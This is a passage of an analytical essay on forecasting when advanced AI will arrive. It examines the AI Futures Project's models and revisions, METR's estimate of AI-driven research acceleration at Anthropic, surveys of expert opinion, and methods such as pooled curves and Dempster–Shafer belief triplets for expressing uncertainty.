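The modelers didn't accept that a forecast should leave out effects nobody can yet measure. Their main argument for acceleration was that a system able to do 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills to do 1,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks takes many. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. At the extreme, the horizon also grows along the curve from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Even at 30 times human speed, an AI would need 33 years to do one 1,000-year task,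 so it is hard to see what developers could change in five weeks to make such a difference.

As the authors point out, steady doubling is also an assumption, and the trend has sped up since they wrote. That supports some acceleration, but it doesn't justify this particular equation, which produces the fixed limit. Lifland called the choice of function "fairly arbitrary" and said the model would ideally include uncertainty about it.

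His revised model gave α a range and let acceleration begin at a later, randomly chosen horizon. The medians for the two versions moved to 2029 and 2030, but the versions still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Lifland's own median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2031 to 2033. He attributed this partly to the corrections and partly to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

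### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model, which represents the research process. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In the model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Both kinds of automation speed up software progress, which raises effective compute and makes the next AI better. Acceleration therefore comes from this feedback loop instead of from a chosen α, although the strength of each link is still an estimate.

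The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is the model's definition of AGI.

Placing the Automated Coder on the scale of effective compute still required METR's time horizon. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. The update used METR's revised measurements and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

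Assuming steady doubling gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. If the 80% horizon is one hour, reaching three years of work takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at Kokotajlo's old pace and 50 at his new one. Also lowering the target reduces this to 44 months. About three quarters of the total reduction comes from the doubling time, which was estimated from data, and the rest comes from one forecaster's impression of a single AI model.

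### Coding speed-up and revenue as new yardsticks

Better measurements of the horizon wouldn't show which horizon an Automated Coder needs. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore added two more ways to set the milestone. Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI makes no difference, the uplift is 1, so they assumed that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a fixed pace. The wait is then

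t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where D is the doubling time, U₀ is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's central values were a D of 5 months, a U₀ of 2 and a U of 20. They give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The other rows change one or two of these values, using figures that the authors discuss.

| Today's uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Arrival |
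|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

The target of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model, and the choice of target shifts the date by only four months. When forecasters used time horizons, their targets differed by a factor of 80. The weak point is now the estimate of today's uplift, which shifts the date by almost three years. This problem is easier to deal with, because researchers can measure today's uplift, at least in principle.

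The speed-up has not been measured well yet. The 1.04 comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a no.

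The other new measure was revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The authors extended that trend and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

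Each author then weighted the three methods, and the model pooled them. All three gave similar dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging and which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as is agreement among climate models that share code.

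### Three forecasters with the same equations

The authors publish separate forecasts instead of a group average. These are their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August medians span a little over two years, but the full curves differ far more.

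| August forecast | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts use the same model and nearly agree on how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, but their 90th percentiles differ by up to 40 years.

Part of the difference comes from what the forecasters do after running the model. They show its output next to an "all-things-considered" forecast that includes their own adjustments. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. IPCC authors do much the same when they downgrade a 90% range to "likely".

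Lifland also adds time for mistakes that nobody has found. In 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while his model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 was closer. Kokotajlo, by contrast, adds no time for structural uncertainty. He adopted the model's dates with slightly more confidence, moved them one month earlier and said he knew of no other strong reason to change them.

Readers can enter their own parameters on the project's website and see how the date shifts. They can't easily change the equations, so they can explore parameter uncertainty much more freely than structural uncertainty.

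Even with this disclosure, several newspapers were confused, reporting in January 2026 that the group had pushed back its prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers had compared two different statistics. The old date, 2027, was a mode, or single most likely year. The new date came from a single run with every parameter set to its median, and the result of such a run can differ from the median of all the runs. That run used Lifland's parameters, but the newspapers presented the date as Kokotajlo's view.

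The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested. Kokotajlo's AGI median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. By April 2026, both had moved back toward the present by about a year and a half. The changes over a longer period are much larger. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

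### How the 2025 predictions scored

*AI 2027* made many predictions specific enough for its authors to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and their August update put it at 70–90%.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
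| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall score depends on the averaging method. Averaging across categories gave 58–66% in February, averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The score for the time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the authors had shared and 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the actual model. titotal had complained about this mismatch between the graph and the model.

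The score of 1.04 is a success, but it only weakly supports the model's shape. titotal's rival curves were close together over the first few months, so a good match at that stage is little evidence of which one will be right in 2028. One of the worst misses was the prediction of how much AI would speed up software research. On one critic's reading of the authors' figures, the actual speed-up was only 17% of the predicted value. Nine months after the grading, a new estimate of AI's effect on research caused the largest change in the authors' forecasts.

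### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

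METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts AECI's growth at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year after.

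| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the top row covers errors in fitting one model to the scores. The next row gives the range of results when METR changes the model, for instance in how it estimates the difficulty of test questions. The lower end of that range, 1.1, is almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

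METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation for METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6.

Whether an acceleration is likely to continue depends on its cause. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had listed several explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. The company might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. AI might be learning general skills that keep producing gains, or it might be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Only the last two would make the acceleration likely to continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested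 several curve shapes on data held back from the fit and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, a different cause from AI doing the research.

Outsiders can't check METR's answer to this question. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could describe what was missing, and says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to 凤凰网, the redactions cover both the evidence that growth in computing doesn't explain the acceleration and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis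 of possible bottlenecks is missing too.

The public can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9 but has to take the 80% on trust. An IPCC team would have to explain such a judgement in its traceable account. METR's access and independence are good reasons to take the guess seriously, but other researchers still can't check it for mistakes.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If better software and more computing each provided half of past progress, and computing keeps growing at its old pace, software progress must triple for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need computing to run experiments, and in Cotra's simple model software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting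 harder to find raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times, while Anthropic's staff say about twelve.

Cotra's figure assumes that progress grows with the square root of labour, so the figures may support each other less than they seem to. If progress instead grew with labour to the power of 0.7, tripling progress would take only 4.8 times the labour.

### The November shift to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They switched to forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now they all thought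 it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They used several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of AI's speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
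| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Presenting the methods side by side is good practice, and it lets readers see that their dates differ by more than a year. But most of the methods start from Anthropic's own data or METR's reading of it, so an error in either would shift several dates at once.

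The bottom row needs the most caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The authors kept the equations and parameter ranges and discarded every run that didn't match that speedup. This is a sound way to update the parameters if the equations are right, but a result with such a low probability under the model is also evidence against the model.

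Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure of the model and 10% sure of a rival that gave the same result a 40% chance. The result is ten times as likely under the rival, so the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 47%. Filtering the runs skips this update. The analysis discusses why the model failed, including possible faults in its structure, but reaches no firm conclusion. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the predicted date later.

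Each of the year's updates mixed new data with changes of method.

| Update | New data | Changes of method or judgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Revised METR horizons and newer AI models | Kokotajlo's lower target for the Automated Coder | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August | Coding speed-ups and revenue | Two new yardsticks, and new weights to pool them | About half a year earlier |
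| November | METR's estimate for Anthropic | Simple extrapolations and filtered runs | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

The largest change in method, made in August, moved the medians least. A single report moved them most, and most of its key evidence is secret. Someone who heard only that the median had moved earlier three times in a row might think the forecasters' knowledge had improved equally each time.

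In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same report differently. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and thinks some people are overreacting. He wasn't surprised by METR's finding, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months.

### Whether to publish a set of curves

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Model, a critic argued that its authors shouldn't each publish one precise curve. A forecaster who has no reason to prefer 40 or 50 for some parameter should keep the whole range between them, which would produce a set of distributions. The critic would still rule out some dates, and thought the pace of AI progress was reason enough to reject a median of 2060 in favour of 2030, even without a precise argument.

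The author who replied agreed that nobody can pin down the parameters. He defended the model as a framework for thinking about timelines and as a more transparent way to explain one's beliefs than words alone. The critic agreed that the model was useful and transparent. But if the authors' beliefs are imprecise, a precise curve misrepresents them, and giving a range instead would still be a quantitative forecast.

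The uplift formula shows how such a range might work. A forecaster with no reason to prefer any value for today's uplift between 1.04 and 4 would report a range of medians from September 2027 to April 2030. But METR believes 1.04 is too low, and the staff survey's estimate is probably too high. A forecaster who accepts both judgements can narrow the range without picking a single value.

The critic's rule is harder to apply to the shape of the curve, because the set of possible shapes has no natural limit. titotal's S-curve fits the early data but never reaches the milestone, so including it would make the set nearly useless for long-range dates. Someone still has to choose which shapes to include, much as climate researchers have to choose which alternative assumptions to test.

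In their August forecasts, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo just under 90%. That range is more informative than any of the three medians, but it is only a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since all three forecasters built their curves on the same equations.

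## Summarising experts who disagree: one broad curve, or separate numbers for support and ignorance

The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the same equations, so their forecasts can't show how much opinion varies among people who think about AI progress in other ways. A survey can reach thousands of researchers, most of whom have never built a forecasting model, but the usual summary of their answers is another pooled curve.

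### From 2,778 answers to one curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey reached about 18,500 people in October 2023, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions.

Two questions were about when machines would outperform people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The first had 1,714 answers and the second 774.

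Each respondent gave three points on their own probability curve. Half were shown the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the years. The others were shown fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year. This is pooling with equal weights, as in the three-model example, but with people in place of models.

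The averaged curve gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Wording the question in terms of full automation of labour moved those dates to 2037 and 2116.

| Question | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, all answers | 2047 |
| Every task, respondents filled in years | 2040 |
| Every task, respondents filled in probabilities | 2057 |
| Every occupation, all answers | 2116 |

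The two medians are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the occupation question had first thought about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, many respondents probably had no settled date in mind before they read the question.

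These dates record what researchers thought in 2023, but they are easily mistaken for newer ones because a journal published the survey in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, still described the survey in early 2026 as the most recent large survey of experts.

### What the average hides

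*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual answers. This table covers the respondents who gave probabilities.

| Milestone | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| Every task within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 55% |
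| Every occupation within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12% |
| Every occupation within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 25% |

The experts' average probability of automating every occupation within 20 years is six times the median, because a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest. For 2080 and 2100, the individual curves cluster near either 0% or 100%, so an average in between describes almost nobody's opinion.

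Respondents may not have realised how much they disagreed. When asked whether their own view of the date differed from that of a typical AI researcher, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". The published graph could also mislead, because the narrow band around its average curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph, according to Adamczewski.

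The pooling method matters too. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation puts the occupation median at 2110, rather than the published 2116. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority thinks full automation will take centuries or never happen. The median is unaffected by how extreme that minority is, so it gives a narrower curve. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice. Another method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, is more sensitive to extreme answers than the ordinary average. If one expert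 gives a 10% chance and another lowers theirs from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

By contrast, replacing the gamma curves with ones that passed exactly through each person's three points barely changed the average, even though some of the gamma curves fitted badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

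Adamczewski would publish the range of opinion next to the pooled curve. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. That range is more useful than a median of 2073 because readers can see from it that there is no consensus.

### Newer surveys and panels

Katja Grace ran the survey again in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. A pooled curve combines the two.

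The panel's latest forecasts for AGI date from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047.

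The median of 2050 is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the 80% and the 50% may come from different experts.

The question is also about what panellists will say, which makes the forecast easy to misreport. In its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the experts had answered a different question. *Introducing LEAP* describes the corrected result, which is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match. An expert who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario could give the same answer while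 seeing no chance of a majority choosing it.

### Who underestimated AI progress

Some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some Todd had made as a LEAP panellist.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
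| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

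Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most panellists. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be 28 years early, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

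Even forecasts made this spring were soon out of date. The median expert on LEAP's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. By titotal's rough ratio, AI had probably reached eight hours by November 2026.

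Older forecasts, from a 2022 tournament on existential risks, show the same pattern. Both experts and superforecasters expected lower scores than AI later achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

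Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. The underestimates were mainly about what AI could do, which is also the subject of the long-range AGI questions.

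Todd explains that one cause was a habit of choosing numbers halfway between a fast trend in AI progress and a slow one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. The fast trend continued, and the halfway numbers, like the merged sea-level median for 2300, fitted neither possibility.

If many forecasters hedged between the same two trends, their similar answers could all share the same error. Under the formula for overlapping climate models, if the errors of 1,714 respondents had a correlation of just 0.1, their average would be about as accurate as that of ten independent people (1,714 / (1 + 1,713 × 0.1)). The correlation is invented, but any plausible value would make the equivalent number of independent people far smaller than 1,714.

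Agreement between methods needs the same caution. Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that the independence of these methods makes the shift stronger evidence. The methods use different procedures, but the people behind them saw the same AI systems come out and read many of the same charts. The common shift is good evidence that the older dates were too late, but much weaker evidence that the new ones are right.

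Forecasters also can't correct for past errors simply by subtracting a few years. The misses in Todd's table may largely reflect one surprise, which is that the fast trend continued, and a forecaster who has already adjusted for it would be correcting twice. But a forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be earlier than this year's should make this year's estimate earlier now. In the IPCC's terms, a survey in which most experts named similar dates would show high agreement, and these track records would be a reason to grade the evidence separately.

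### The case for one broad curve

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a single curve can express the fact that nobody knows the date, if it is wide enough. He gives two reasons for a wide curve. First, smart, well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about AI timelines for years, using evidence that no one person can fully judge. Someone with a narrow curve has to believe that most of these people are very unlikely to be right, yet when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to have the better view about half the time. Second, many of the experts have broad curves themselves, even those famous for predicting that AI will come soon.

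Disagreement between experts can make a pooled curve much wider than each expert's own. Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone around 2030 and another around 2045, each with a standard deviation of three years. If each thinks the other is just as likely to be right, both end up with the same pooled curve, centred on 2037.5. Its variance is 3² from their individual uncertainty plus 7.5² from their disagreement, so its standard deviation is about eight years.

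Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years ahead. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of technological progress. Ord thinks policymakers would be better off hearing that the date is largely unknown than hearing only the median. Most people who hear "four years" will assume the forecaster means three to five, and will dismiss the forecast when the date passes.

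A plan should then cover the whole width of the curve. A minister can't pick a convenient date just because experts consider it credible, any more than a mayor can ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Waiting for certainty won't work either, because it will probably come only once the change is under way. Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. People who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to produce results. Ord expects a book to need about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no risk of being too late.

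That calculation needs a probability. A more general argument for a single curve is that anyone who has to act will behave as if they had some odds in mind, so they may as well make the odds explicit and consistent. Suppose an agency spends £10 million on a programme that would prevent £50 million of harm if AGI arrives by 2030, but rejects another £10 million programme that would prevent £100 million of harm in that case. Funding the first makes sense only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 20%, and rejecting the second makes sense only if it is below 10%. No probability justifies both decisions, and the agency could have prevented twice as much harm for the same money.

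This argument is strong, but it shows only that the agency's decisions should fit at least one set of odds, not which set. An agency that thought the chance was between 5% and 30% could avoid the mistake just by noticing that the rejected programme was better at any probability.

The main objection to a pooled curve is that its weights are arbitrary. Ord suggests that readers could do worse than to mix the curves of three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. Adding a fourth expert with short or long timelines would change the result. A survey gives every respondent equal weight, but choosing whom to ask is also a form of weighting. A comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Authors at machine-learning conferences are also selected, for their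 skill at research rather than at forecasting.

Widening the curve to cover expert disagreement does not protect against errors that most experts share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd's figures. Most of the group had been wrong in the same direction, so pooling their views could not have centred the curve correctly. Ord's range of three to 100 years is wide enough to allow for many such errors, but that width comes from Ord's judgement as well as from the disagreement.

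A broad curve also can't show why it is broad. The pooled probability of a milestone is 50% if 100 experts each give it a 50% chance, but also if half of them are certain it will happen and half are certain it won't. In the second case, a policymaker should find out what each side thinks it knows.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting ignorance as a separate number. The brief is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but its method works for any yes-or-no question. The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

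Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- **Belief** is the share that the evidence supports. One side certainly has a star, so belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides certainly have no star, so plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
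- A probability estimate might be 1/3, or 33%, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, measures ignorance. If you looked at the remaining sides, the gap would be zero and all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is the support for an outcome, N is the support against it and I is the ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C / (C + N).

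Very different triplets can produce the same probability. In an earlier study, a group of people concerned about AI estimated a 0.25 probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Lohn gives two triplets that fit this number.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

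The top triplet describes someone who has all the relevant evidence, three quarters of which counts against a catastrophe, while the bottom one describes someone who knows almost nothing. A government might prepare for a known risk in the first case and pay for research in the second.

However, the last column depends on how the analyst treats the ignorance. Splitting it equally between the two outcomes would give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5, for the bottom triplet, and 42% instead of 33% for the die. The triplet shows how much is unknown, but turning it back into a probability requires the same kind of arbitrary choice as weighting models.

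Triplets can also show where experts disagree. Sceptics in the same study put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001, 250 times lower than the concerned group did. Lohn points out that the two groups could still see equal support for a catastrophe. The sceptics might have [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. Nobody asked either group for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

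### Combining two witnesses

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Lohn introduces it with the example of a murder that has one culprit and two witnesses. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An accusation is true if the witness is reliable and is no evidence either way if the witness is not. Mrs Peacock's testimony therefore gives 80% support to Mustard's guilt and none to his innocence.

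The rule multiplies the probabilities for each combination, discards any combination that contradicts itself, and scales up the rest until they add up to 100%.

| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Before scaling | Supports | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% | Contradiction | Removed |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% | Mustard's guilt | 50% |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% | Plum's guilt | 37.5% |
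| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% | Neither | 12.5% |

The witnesses can't both be right, so the rule removes 60% of the total and divides the other rows by 0.4, a step called normalising. Belief in Mustard's guilt is now 50% and its plausibility 62.5%. A juror who sees only these results can't tell that the witnesses contradicted each other in most of the cases.

Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to the ignorance. Belief in Mustard's guilt is then 20%, and its plausibility is 85% because plausibility also includes the 65% assigned to ignorance.

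If the reliabilities are right, Dempster's rule is sensible, since two contradictory accusations can't both be true. But a conflict this large is a reason to doubt the reliabilities, which the rule takes as given. The AI Futures Project's filtered simulation had the same weakness.

For two triplets about a single outcome, the conflict is

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

and Dempster's rule gives

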